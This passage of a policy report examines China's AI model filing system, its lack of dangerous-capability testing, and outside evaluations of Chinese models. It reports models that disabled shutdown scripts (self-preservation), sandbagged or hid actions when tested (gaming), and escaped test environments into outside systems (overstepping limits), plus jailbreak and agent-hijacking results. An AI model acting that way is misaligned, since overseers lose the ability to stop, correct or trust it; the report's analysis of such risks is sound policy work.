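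For some rare failures, testers may be able to avoid millions of trials by dividing the path to failure into stages. If a system reaches a risky intermediate state once in 100 attempts, moves from there to a worse one once in 100, and then fails once in 100, the overall rate is one in a million. A few thousand trials at each stage would give a reasonable estimate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses a form of this method for agents. The method requires testers to start the system from the intermediate states, and it misses failures that arise by another route.

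Confirming that the version in use is the one that was tested is partly a hardware problem. Simple comparisons of answers are unreliable because answers vary even when a company is running the model it claims to run. *One Token Is Enough* notes that this has led researchers to propose hardware attestation, in which the computer running the model produces a signed report of what it has loaded. The report would have to cover every machine that serves the public, since a company could otherwise run the approved version on a few machines and something else on the rest.

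Even with much deeper access, a determined company might deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible anywhere, for technical and organisational reasons.

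## Testing for dangerous capabilities

A company can complete a model filing in China without anyone having to test whether its model could mount a cyberattack, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. None of these dangers is among the 31 risks in the national standard, and TC260 dropped the one sentence in the earlier document that mentioned them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider set of Chinese AI rules and found that they mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

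CAC officials keep their own test questions secret, so they may still ask about malware or pathogens. But such questions would mostly test whether a chatbot refuses to answer. A dangerous-capability test is meant to measure what the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals. Zhang and colleagues describe three common methods: quizzes on dangerous knowledge, long tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The standard's tests consist of single questions and answers, so they could at most replace the quizzes.

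Zhang Linghan directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law. She said in an interview that China doesn't require regular red teaming of frontier models and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI.

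China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines cover AI-generated cyberattacks and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues still consider measures to prevent a catastrophe underdeveloped.

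Several other bodies in China work on these dangers outside the filing system.

| Effort | Who runs it | Binding? | Does it test for the three dangers? | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework | TC260, guided by the CAC | No | No, it is guidance | Not applicable |
| CAICT evaluations | A government-affiliated research institute | No | Partly, through attack code | Mostly without model names |
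| Benchmark announced in July 2026 | A research centre led by MIIT | Not announced as binding | Not among its six stated subjects | Still at the recruiting stage in July |
| Safety commitments | Companies, through industry bodies | No | Companies promise to assess misuse | Rarely |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | No | Yes, all three | Yes, in a technical report |

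### The governance framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official Chinese text on these dangers. TC260, the committee behind the filing standard, has issued a new version each September since 2024, so it knows these risks well. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre among the drafters of the third version, released on 14 September 2026. The framework is not binding, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products.

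TC260 already said in the first version that it could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. In version 2.0, of September 2025, TC260 added that such a system might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "preventing loss of control" one of its governance principles.

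In Version 2.0, TC260 also warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. AI systems inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing official concern about both the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the same version introduced principles for grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The last criterion could matter a good deal for capability testing, because the filing rules give a weak chatbot and a very strong one the same duties if both are open to the public. A grade based partly on intelligence could single out the strong one for extra tests.

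TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives more detail on what models have already done. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed their actions, to get a more favourable result. Some also broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. The last example resembles an intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026, which Hugging Face analysed with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Straits Times.

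TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to control a model, to interrupt it and to trust the results of safety tests. The unreliable test results could be a problem for the filing system, because officials question models through special test accounts. The committee also sees problems with both closed and open models. A closed model's safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit because its developer designs them alone. Users of an open model can weaken or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot then repair every copy.

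TC260 distinguishes cyberattacks by people who use a model as a weapon from attacks that an agent starts by itself. An agent might start one while pursuing a legitimate task, and in serious cases could cause a large-scale incident without warning. In the preface, TC260 also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development, and asks whether people will still be able to foresee and control where the technology goes. Its principles include a call for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risk.

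A developer could agree with all of this without testing anything. People who worked on the framework have been fairly open about how much is missing. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, says that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. These checks are more ordinary than a bioweapons evaluation, but in September 2026 he thought they were not yet in place.

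In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes an assessment system that combines companies' own tests with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The filing system already includes company tests and some spot checks. Third-party verification would be the main addition, and would be valuable if the verifier could choose its own tests. It is currently optional, according to The Straits Times.

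The CAC and other agencies have also begun to write more specific rules for AI agents. Joint guidelines from May 2026 tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Being able to stop an agent is useful, but a developer could follow this advice without measuring what its agent can do.

### Tests by state institutes

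Among state-affiliated bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) comes closest to testing for dangerous capabilities. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and works with the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a state-backed association, to persuade companies to take part. ChinAI had earlier compared three Chinese safety evaluations and judged CAICT's the best for regular updates.

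In July 2025, CAICT released results for 15 models that write computer code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four came from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek.

| CAICT's rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Zhang and colleagues report that one of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is close to what foreign governments would want to know about cyber risk, but it isn't quite a test of capability, because a model could do well either by being unable to write the code or by refusing to. The difference matters for open-weight models, because someone could retrain one to stop refusing.

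CAICT published most of these results without naming the models, so a foreign government can learn that 11 of 15 Chinese coding models posed a medium or high risk but would struggle to apply this to any particular product. Neither ChinAI nor Zhang and colleagues mention any effect on the filings of services that used the two high-risk models.

CAICT's other published findings are mostly about content. With Ant Group, a financial technology company, it examined the reasoning text DeepSeek's R1 produces before it answers, and found sensitive material in 6% of cases. It also reported that a Chinese reasoning model it did not name produced harmful content at a 200% higher rate when testers tried to coax it. Jailbreak tests like these add something the filing standard lacks, but they don't show how much harm the model could help someone do.

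For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The programme included coding models, AI agents and smartphones. A developer that expects a poor grade can presumably stay away, so holding a certificate is more informative about a company than lacking one. In the preface to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT writes that AI is harder to test than traditional computer systems and that defences are still at an exploratory stage.

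A newer safety benchmark is being developed by the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which is under MIIT. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported on 13 July that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The centre said that current frameworks could not meet the complex needs of safety governance. Its benchmark would cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 specific risks in five categories.

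The filing standard also lists 31 risks in five groups, so the centre probably started from the same list. The centre would add stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds a system large amounts of unusual input to see what breaks, and would look for jailbreaks. Some questions about loss of control might fit under "value alignment". But Chen names false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks as the targets, and the six subjects include neither cyberattacks nor biological weapons.

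### Company promises and CnAISDA

Most of the promises to test for severe dangers have come from companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed safety commitments organised by the AIIA. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming. A new version followed at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and its signatories included five companies that had not signed the first. Under the new version, signatories should strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but the phrase is vague and a company could read it differently.

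Chinese developers have a poor record of publishing safety information. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, surveyed 13 of them and found that only three had published results of risk evaluations. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined 17 other companies in promising to set thresholds for intolerable risks and publish their safety frameworks. By December 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had failed to keep the promise, including all three Chinese companies.

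According to a press report cited by Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities but has not disclosed the results. If that is right, at least one leading developer already has the kind of evidence that regulators could request in a filing.

The clearest Chinese template for such tests is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory released with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk in cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model nears a yellow line should add protections and oversight before continuing, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

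In biology, for example, one of the framework's red lines is a model that makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. A developer would test how close a model is to that line using published question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. Both measure a model's knowledge and reasoning about biology, which is only a rough guide to how much it would help a person in a laboratory. The developer should also predict the model's capabilities before training by extrapolating from smaller models, and keep monitoring it after release.

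The laboratory published a technical report applying the framework the same month. A study that Zhang and colleagues cite found that the laboratory's evaluations were converging with those in the United States and Britain. A foreign expert could therefore understand the results fairly easily. But no Chinese developer has to run the tests, and the laboratory has no power to delay a release.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) called its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, but warned of substantial challenges at home and growing tension abroad. The month after the paper was published, CnAISDA convened the session at which companies updated their safety commitments,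 but its role was to coordinate, and the companies continued to do the testing for dangerous capabilities themselves. Britain's institute, by contrast, tests models itself, including Chinese ones.

CnAISDA's position also looks less secure than it did in mid-2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAIO), a China-led international body, would replace it as the country's main body for AI safety governance. The principles in TC260's 2026 framework support this prediction, since they name WAIO as a platform for international cooperation. WAIO may be a better place for governments to negotiate, but an international forum would not make up for the lack of a national testing body.

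### Adding capability tests to the filing

Hogue-Spears argues that China could fill much of this gap with the system it already has. Moving the security assessment from content to capabilities would need "no new legal theory", only standards for when a review is necessary and what evidence a developer must submit. A company would disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities in its filing and face stricter checks after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools. The authorities could also set conditions on who gets access.

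If a Chinese developer produced a model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos, Hogue-Spears thinks the authorities would probably test it first with government agencies and trusted institutions. Approved customers would then get access through a monitored API, with real-name registration and logs, and the public would get a reduced version later. He compares this with an American executive order of June 2026, which told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that could give them access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Chinese officials start from a stronger position because filing is already compulsory for public services.

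The legal part of the argument is convincing, though limited. The CAC has already based its whole pre-launch testing procedure on the vague wording of Article 17, and adding a cyber test would be a smaller step. TC260 could also restore its old sentence on long-term risks, this time with a test attached.

A new standard would not change who has to file, so it would miss models kept in-house and, apparently, weights posted for download, two of the cases where a capability test would matter most. To cover these cases, officials could use informal pressure or the CAC could write a new rule, but either step would go beyond adding a form to an existing filing. Hogue-Spears concedes that open weights would be the hardest decision, because nobody can withdraw them once they are posted and they are China's most successful way of spreading its models abroad.

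Zhang and colleagues propose a more demanding change, under which the CAC would approve a filing only if the developer has a frontier safety policy and its model passes dangerous-capability tests. In such a policy, the developer commits in advance to apply specified safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability. For example, a company might commit to restrict access to a model once tests show that it could substantially help a novice make a pathogen.

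The proposal would add to both halves of the existing procedure. A company would include the policy with the documents it already prepares, and the policy would have to name several thresholds beyond what the company's current model can do. The capability tests would become part of the existing assessment of the 31 risks, and developers of frontier models might have to run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests and report the results. Regulators could set the thresholds themselves or let companies choose them, as California does under a law in force since January 2026.

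Letting companies choose would repeat a weakness of the current self-assessment. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can lead to under-reporting, and that even good tests can miss a danger nobody foresaw. They argue for making the policies compulsory partly because of events in the United States. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A regulator has good reason to make such commitments compulsory if companies can withdraw them when competition gets harder.

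They also suggest placing the duty in a future AI law. Unlike a filing condition, a law could apply to anyone who develops a frontier model, even if the public never uses it.

### Who could run the tests

The CAC built its testing around content, and the same officials probably could not judge whether a model can break into a power grid. The problem extends beyond the CAC. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and two colleagues have argued that bureaucratic regulators are inherently limited in how well they can respond to rapid technological change.

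Capability tests would also require different staff and equipment. An official can tell fairly quickly whether an answer about Xi Jinping is acceptable, but it takes a virologist to judge whether instructions for growing a virus would work. A human uplift study needs volunteers and a safe task that resembles the dangerous one. A cyber test needs realistic networks for the model to attack, isolated so that it can't reach anything else. Testers would also have to consider whether the model was hiding its abilities, which TC260 says models have already done.

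The CAC could get help with this. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the tests, CAICT has a testing programme, and the CAC may already outsource its content tests. Other state bodies have shown an understanding of AI agents. When OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, the national computer emergency response team warned that it might misinterpret users' instructions and delete emails or important production data. MIIT warned through its vulnerability database of unauthorised actions and malicious takeover. Central regulators then restricted the use of OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned companies.

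Those warnings came after OpenClaw was in use, so they are evidence of expertise but not of testing before release. It would make sense for specialists to run the tests and for the CAC, which can already keep a service from opening, to make the decision. There is no public sign yet that the CAC has asked for such tests or made a filing depend on one.

### Legislation announced in November 2026

China may eventually place these duties in law. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the innovation and high-tech department at the National Development and Reform Commission, spoke about AI at a commission press conference on 3 November 2026. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI but would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive one.

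The plans go beyond a single statute. Wang described legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others. The standards could therefore apply to a model before its developer offers it to anyone. AiSeek gives neither a text nor a timetable, and it is unclear whether the standards would be mandatory or would require tests for any of the three dangers.

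In remarks carried by Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang also said that no company, industry or country could solve AI safety alone. He called for governments to develop safety standards together and to coordinate on reporting vulnerabilities, warning of risks and responding to incidents, but he did not propose exchanging model test results.

The State Council had already signalled in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 that AI legislation was on the way, which is a reason to be cautious about the timing. Meanwhile, scholars have produced their own drafts. A model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, first published in 2023, would require providers to assess the risks of their models before and during deployment and to manage those risks through a system set up in advance.

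## What independent tests of Chinese models show

Officials approve a particular service, which they question through test accounts. Outside researchers usually test the developer interface or downloaded weights instead. None of the main published tests systematically examined a filed chatbot in the form its users see, so the results are indirect evidence about official approval. They still show fairly clearly that Chinese developers tightly control what their models say about politics, while their safeguards against misuse are uneven and often weak.

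### Political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nearly every model each question in 100 separate conversations, for about 14,500 answers per model. They used developer interfaces, not the consumer chatbots.

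| Model | Date | Refused, when asked in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–2.8% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist the authorities arrested.

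Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese models refused more often than American ones because they had learned from censored Chinese text or were less capable. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models shrank a great deal, which it shouldn't have done if the Chinese models were just weaker or more cautious in general. Neither explanation can account for the whole gap, although Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation caused the rest.

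ChatGLM's developer released the tested version before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. That version refused far less than the three later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins may also explain the difference.

Officials would probably not mind most of the errors in the table. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That may be an ordinary hallucination, but the answer reveals nothing that censors want to hide. A model can satisfy a content regulator by refusing, changing the subject or being wrong, so refusal rates ranging from 10% to 60% don't necessarily mean that some companies comply much better than others.

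The figures may also understate how strict the filed services are. When Pan and Xu tested some systems by hand, they found that the services censored whole conversations and accounts as well as single answers. Ernie Bot responded to certain prompts by starting a new conversation and erasing the old one from the user's history. The services sometimes censor more than officials are likely to want. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

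CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives, according to CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2025). There is no comparable figure for the Chinese models of 2026. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, the US congressman Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI no longer publishes results of this kind.

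### The categories of the filing standard

The closest public check of the official criteria comes from China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, February 2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on CHiSafetyBench, a set of Chinese test questions that follows the 31 risks of the 2024 filing document. One part tests whether the model recognises risky content in multiple-choice questions, and the other tests whether it declines risky questions about politics and discrimination. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers used DeepSeek's interface or downloaded weights, and it doesn't describe a test of the DeepSeek app.

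| Result | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Best older Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised risky content, all five groups | 84% | 71% | 91% |
| Recognised it, political values | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Recognised it, discrimination | 67% | 50% | 87% |
| Refused risky questions, overall | 60% | 68% | 78% |
| Refused them, political values | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| Refused them, discrimination | 24% | 32% | 60% |
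| Gave harmful answers | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

The best older model varies by row, but it is always one of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models. In the last two political and harmful-answer rows, it is tied with or close to others in the same series.

The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no model in the study came near that overall. The models might still have passed a filing, because each company writes its own refusal questions. At least some of the benchmark's questions also came at the end of longer conversations, which the standard doesn't require. The gap between 68% and 95% gives some idea of how much the refusal rate depends on who writes the test.

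R1 refused more political questions than any other model and nearly met the official refusal quota, but it refused only a third of the questions about discrimination. The standard sets the same quota for each risk in both groups. Companies may have worked harder on the subject they expect officials to care about. Many questions about discrimination may also have harmless answers. R1 answered most of them without producing anything the researchers classed as harmful, so its low refusal rate is a poor measure of how dangerous its answers are.

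R1's poor multiple-choice score on political values may partly reflect caution. When asked about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, R1 replied cautiously and did not pick an option, and the benchmark may count such replies as errors.

It is hard to tell how later models would do on this test, because the Qwen, Baichuan, ChatGLM and Yi models it compared were already old by February 2025 and it has no obvious public successor for DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* examined whether Chinese organisations had maintained three safety benchmarks, one from September 2023. CAICT's July 2025 grades, which ChinAI reported, cover newer models but use the institute's own risk levels.

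### Safeguards against misuse

A good content score is weak evidence of how a model responds to someone trying to misuse it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite an earlier test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. NIST reported that in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. R1 gave no harmful answers on the China Unicom benchmark, and although the questions differ too much for a direct comparison, that record clearly did not carry over to determined attackers.

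CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) is more detailed. Z.ai released the model's weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded them and ran them on its own servers, so it did not test Z.ai's chatbot or developer interface. CAISI warns that results from those could differ, especially for safeguards.

The cyber results depended heavily on how testers framed the work. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that required developing working attacks on known software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. If those ten tasks were a random sample, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 26%. Even so, a test made up of single questions, like the one in the filing standard, could easily cover the first kind of request and miss the second.

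GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The testers scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct, so the results don't show how much it would help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2's best result was on agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent carry out a malicious task. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that an automated system developed for each model, though not as long as the closed American models. This is progress, but there is no particular reason to credit the filing system, since the standard's tests don't cover hijacking.

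In the safeguard tests, the American models ran with the extra filters that their public versions have, while GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in the model itself, so the comparison is not quite like for like. This fairly tests what somebody gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but Z.ai may have filters on its filed service that would have blocked some of the answers.

Z.ai described the model's coding ability as roughly between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software benchmark. Z.ai published no results of its own for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

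Two weeks later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the agencies ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

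Kimi K3 was worse at developing exploits than the strongest American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model scored 32.2% on an exploit-development benchmark, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target, the most severe level of attack, in any of 41 tasks. The American models did so in 20 on average, though with their extra safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's limited ability was somewhat reassuring for a government worried about misuse, but its safeguards were not. Khanna adds that the model escaped a testing environment in August.

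CAISI's other recent evaluations of Chinese models mainly measure capability. CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. It tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

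These assessments date quickly. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4, as Willison (2026) noted in late November. Moonshot has released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on Moonshot's own benchmarks, according to Willison (2026). CAISI does not appear to have published an assessment of either model. If Moonshot's figures are right, the July finding that its best model was far behind is out of date. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its interface first and promised the weights by 4 November, so outsiders had at least some chance to test the model before anyone could download it.

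### How much developers publish

Companies could fill some of these gaps by publishing their own results, but Chinese developers rarely do. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Public safety information | Releases | Share |
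|---|---|---|
| A result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The releases in the second row are also counted in the first. The table leaves out 13 releases, which presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The count covers only what companies published, and a company may have tested any of the 813 models privately. It would leave out tests done for a filing, even one that passed the official review, because the CAC keeps the self-assessments confidential. The 2024 filing document called for a company to assess at least 3,600 answers, and the national standard that replaced it in November 2025 calls for at least 2,600.

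Some of the releases also came before model filing existed. The count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, so the share could be higher for widely used models. Still, someone deciding whether to adopt a new Chinese model, or a government deciding whether to worry about one, will usually have no published safety result to start from at launch.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a broader review published in December, was more favorable to the Chinese companies. Its reviewers commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires, including content labels and incident reporting, and noted that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risks. Weak disclosure is also a problem outside China. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack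 numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

### Which company claims approval supports

Approval is most informative when a company claims that its chatbot avoids forbidden political content. Officials test for this directly, companies that fail lose their market, and the models outsiders have tested behave much as you would expect under that pressure. This evidence is still circumstantial, and most of it comes from models from 2023 and early 2025.

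A claim that the service avoids discrimination has less support. The standard covers discrimination in detail, but the DeepSeek models refused few of the relevant questions. Their rate of harmful answers was also low, so it is hard to call the few refusals a failure.

Approval seems to be very weak evidence that a model will resist jailbreaks or refuse to help with cyberattacks and sensitive biology. DeepSeek's models resisted jailbreaks poorly. GLM-5.2 resisted them better but helped with every exploit task, and Kimi K3 attempted attacks despite its safeguards. Some tests used developer interfaces or downloaded weights, and in others the form of access is unclear, so the filed chatbots may be safer.

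Independent tests provide no evidence about whether a company declared all its training data, assessed itself honestly, or still gives users the version that officials approved. The published tests also don't measure whether a filed service could act outside human control.

Researchers could fairly easily test how much a filed chatbot's results depend on the company's filters by putting the same questions to the chatbot, the developer interface and the downloaded weights of one model in the same week. If the chatbot did much better than the other two, the filters would account for most of its good results, and approval of the service would be weak evidence about the underlying model.

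## What China could declare to other states from its files

China and the United States have agreed to hold talks about AI and set up a channel for incidents. Neither government has publicly proposed exchanging test results or technical information about particular models. If China wanted to make a formal statement to another state about one of its models, it would probably start from the CAC's files. Those files support some statements much better than others.

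### The dialogue and the incident channel

Chinese and U.S. officials first met for formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that public accounts of the meeting included no major agreements. Two years later, after Trump visited Beijing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents wanted a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

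The dialogue began in September 2026, during trade negotiations in New York and Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). They held a first round, promised another by the end of November and agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

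Both governments announced the result during or just after Xi's state visit, in almost the same words. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese State Council's text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the ordinary term.

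Neither text defines an incident. In the preparatory talks, the American side proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

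The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to keep talking to Washington but called for a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its centre, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

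The most specific Chinese agenda comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster. A person on the Chinese negotiating side had told 玉渊谭天 that time was short in September and the two countries would take up concrete questions in November. The commentary suggests agreeing on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country fails to report.

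On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later it was still not publicly known who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted.

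Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's readout, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump named superintelligence as one area for more cooperation. The readout contains nothing about test results, the incident channel or a second round of the dialogue. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese readout has only the general phrase about human control. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

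Bessent's remark about testing is the closest either government has come to proposing an exchange of test results, but it concerns methods. American officials could explain in detail how they test a model for hacking ability without revealing how any model scored. The two governments might share information about a particular model through the incident channel, but only after something had gone wrong.

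If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into foreign computers, officials could find the name of the employee responsible for the algorithm in the company's algorithm filing with the CAC. They would still have to ask the company which version had done it. The CAC would also have to pass the information to He's trade team, which runs the dialogue.

### Five possible declarations

The table sets out five declarations, from the easiest to the most ambitious, with the best available record for each.

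| Declaration | Closest record | Who holds it | How old it may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named service completed filing | The filing number and the papers behind it | The central CAC and a provincial office | Up to three years |
| It passed stated content tests | The company's self-assessment, and officials' own results if they kept them | The company and the CAC | Usually as old as the filing |
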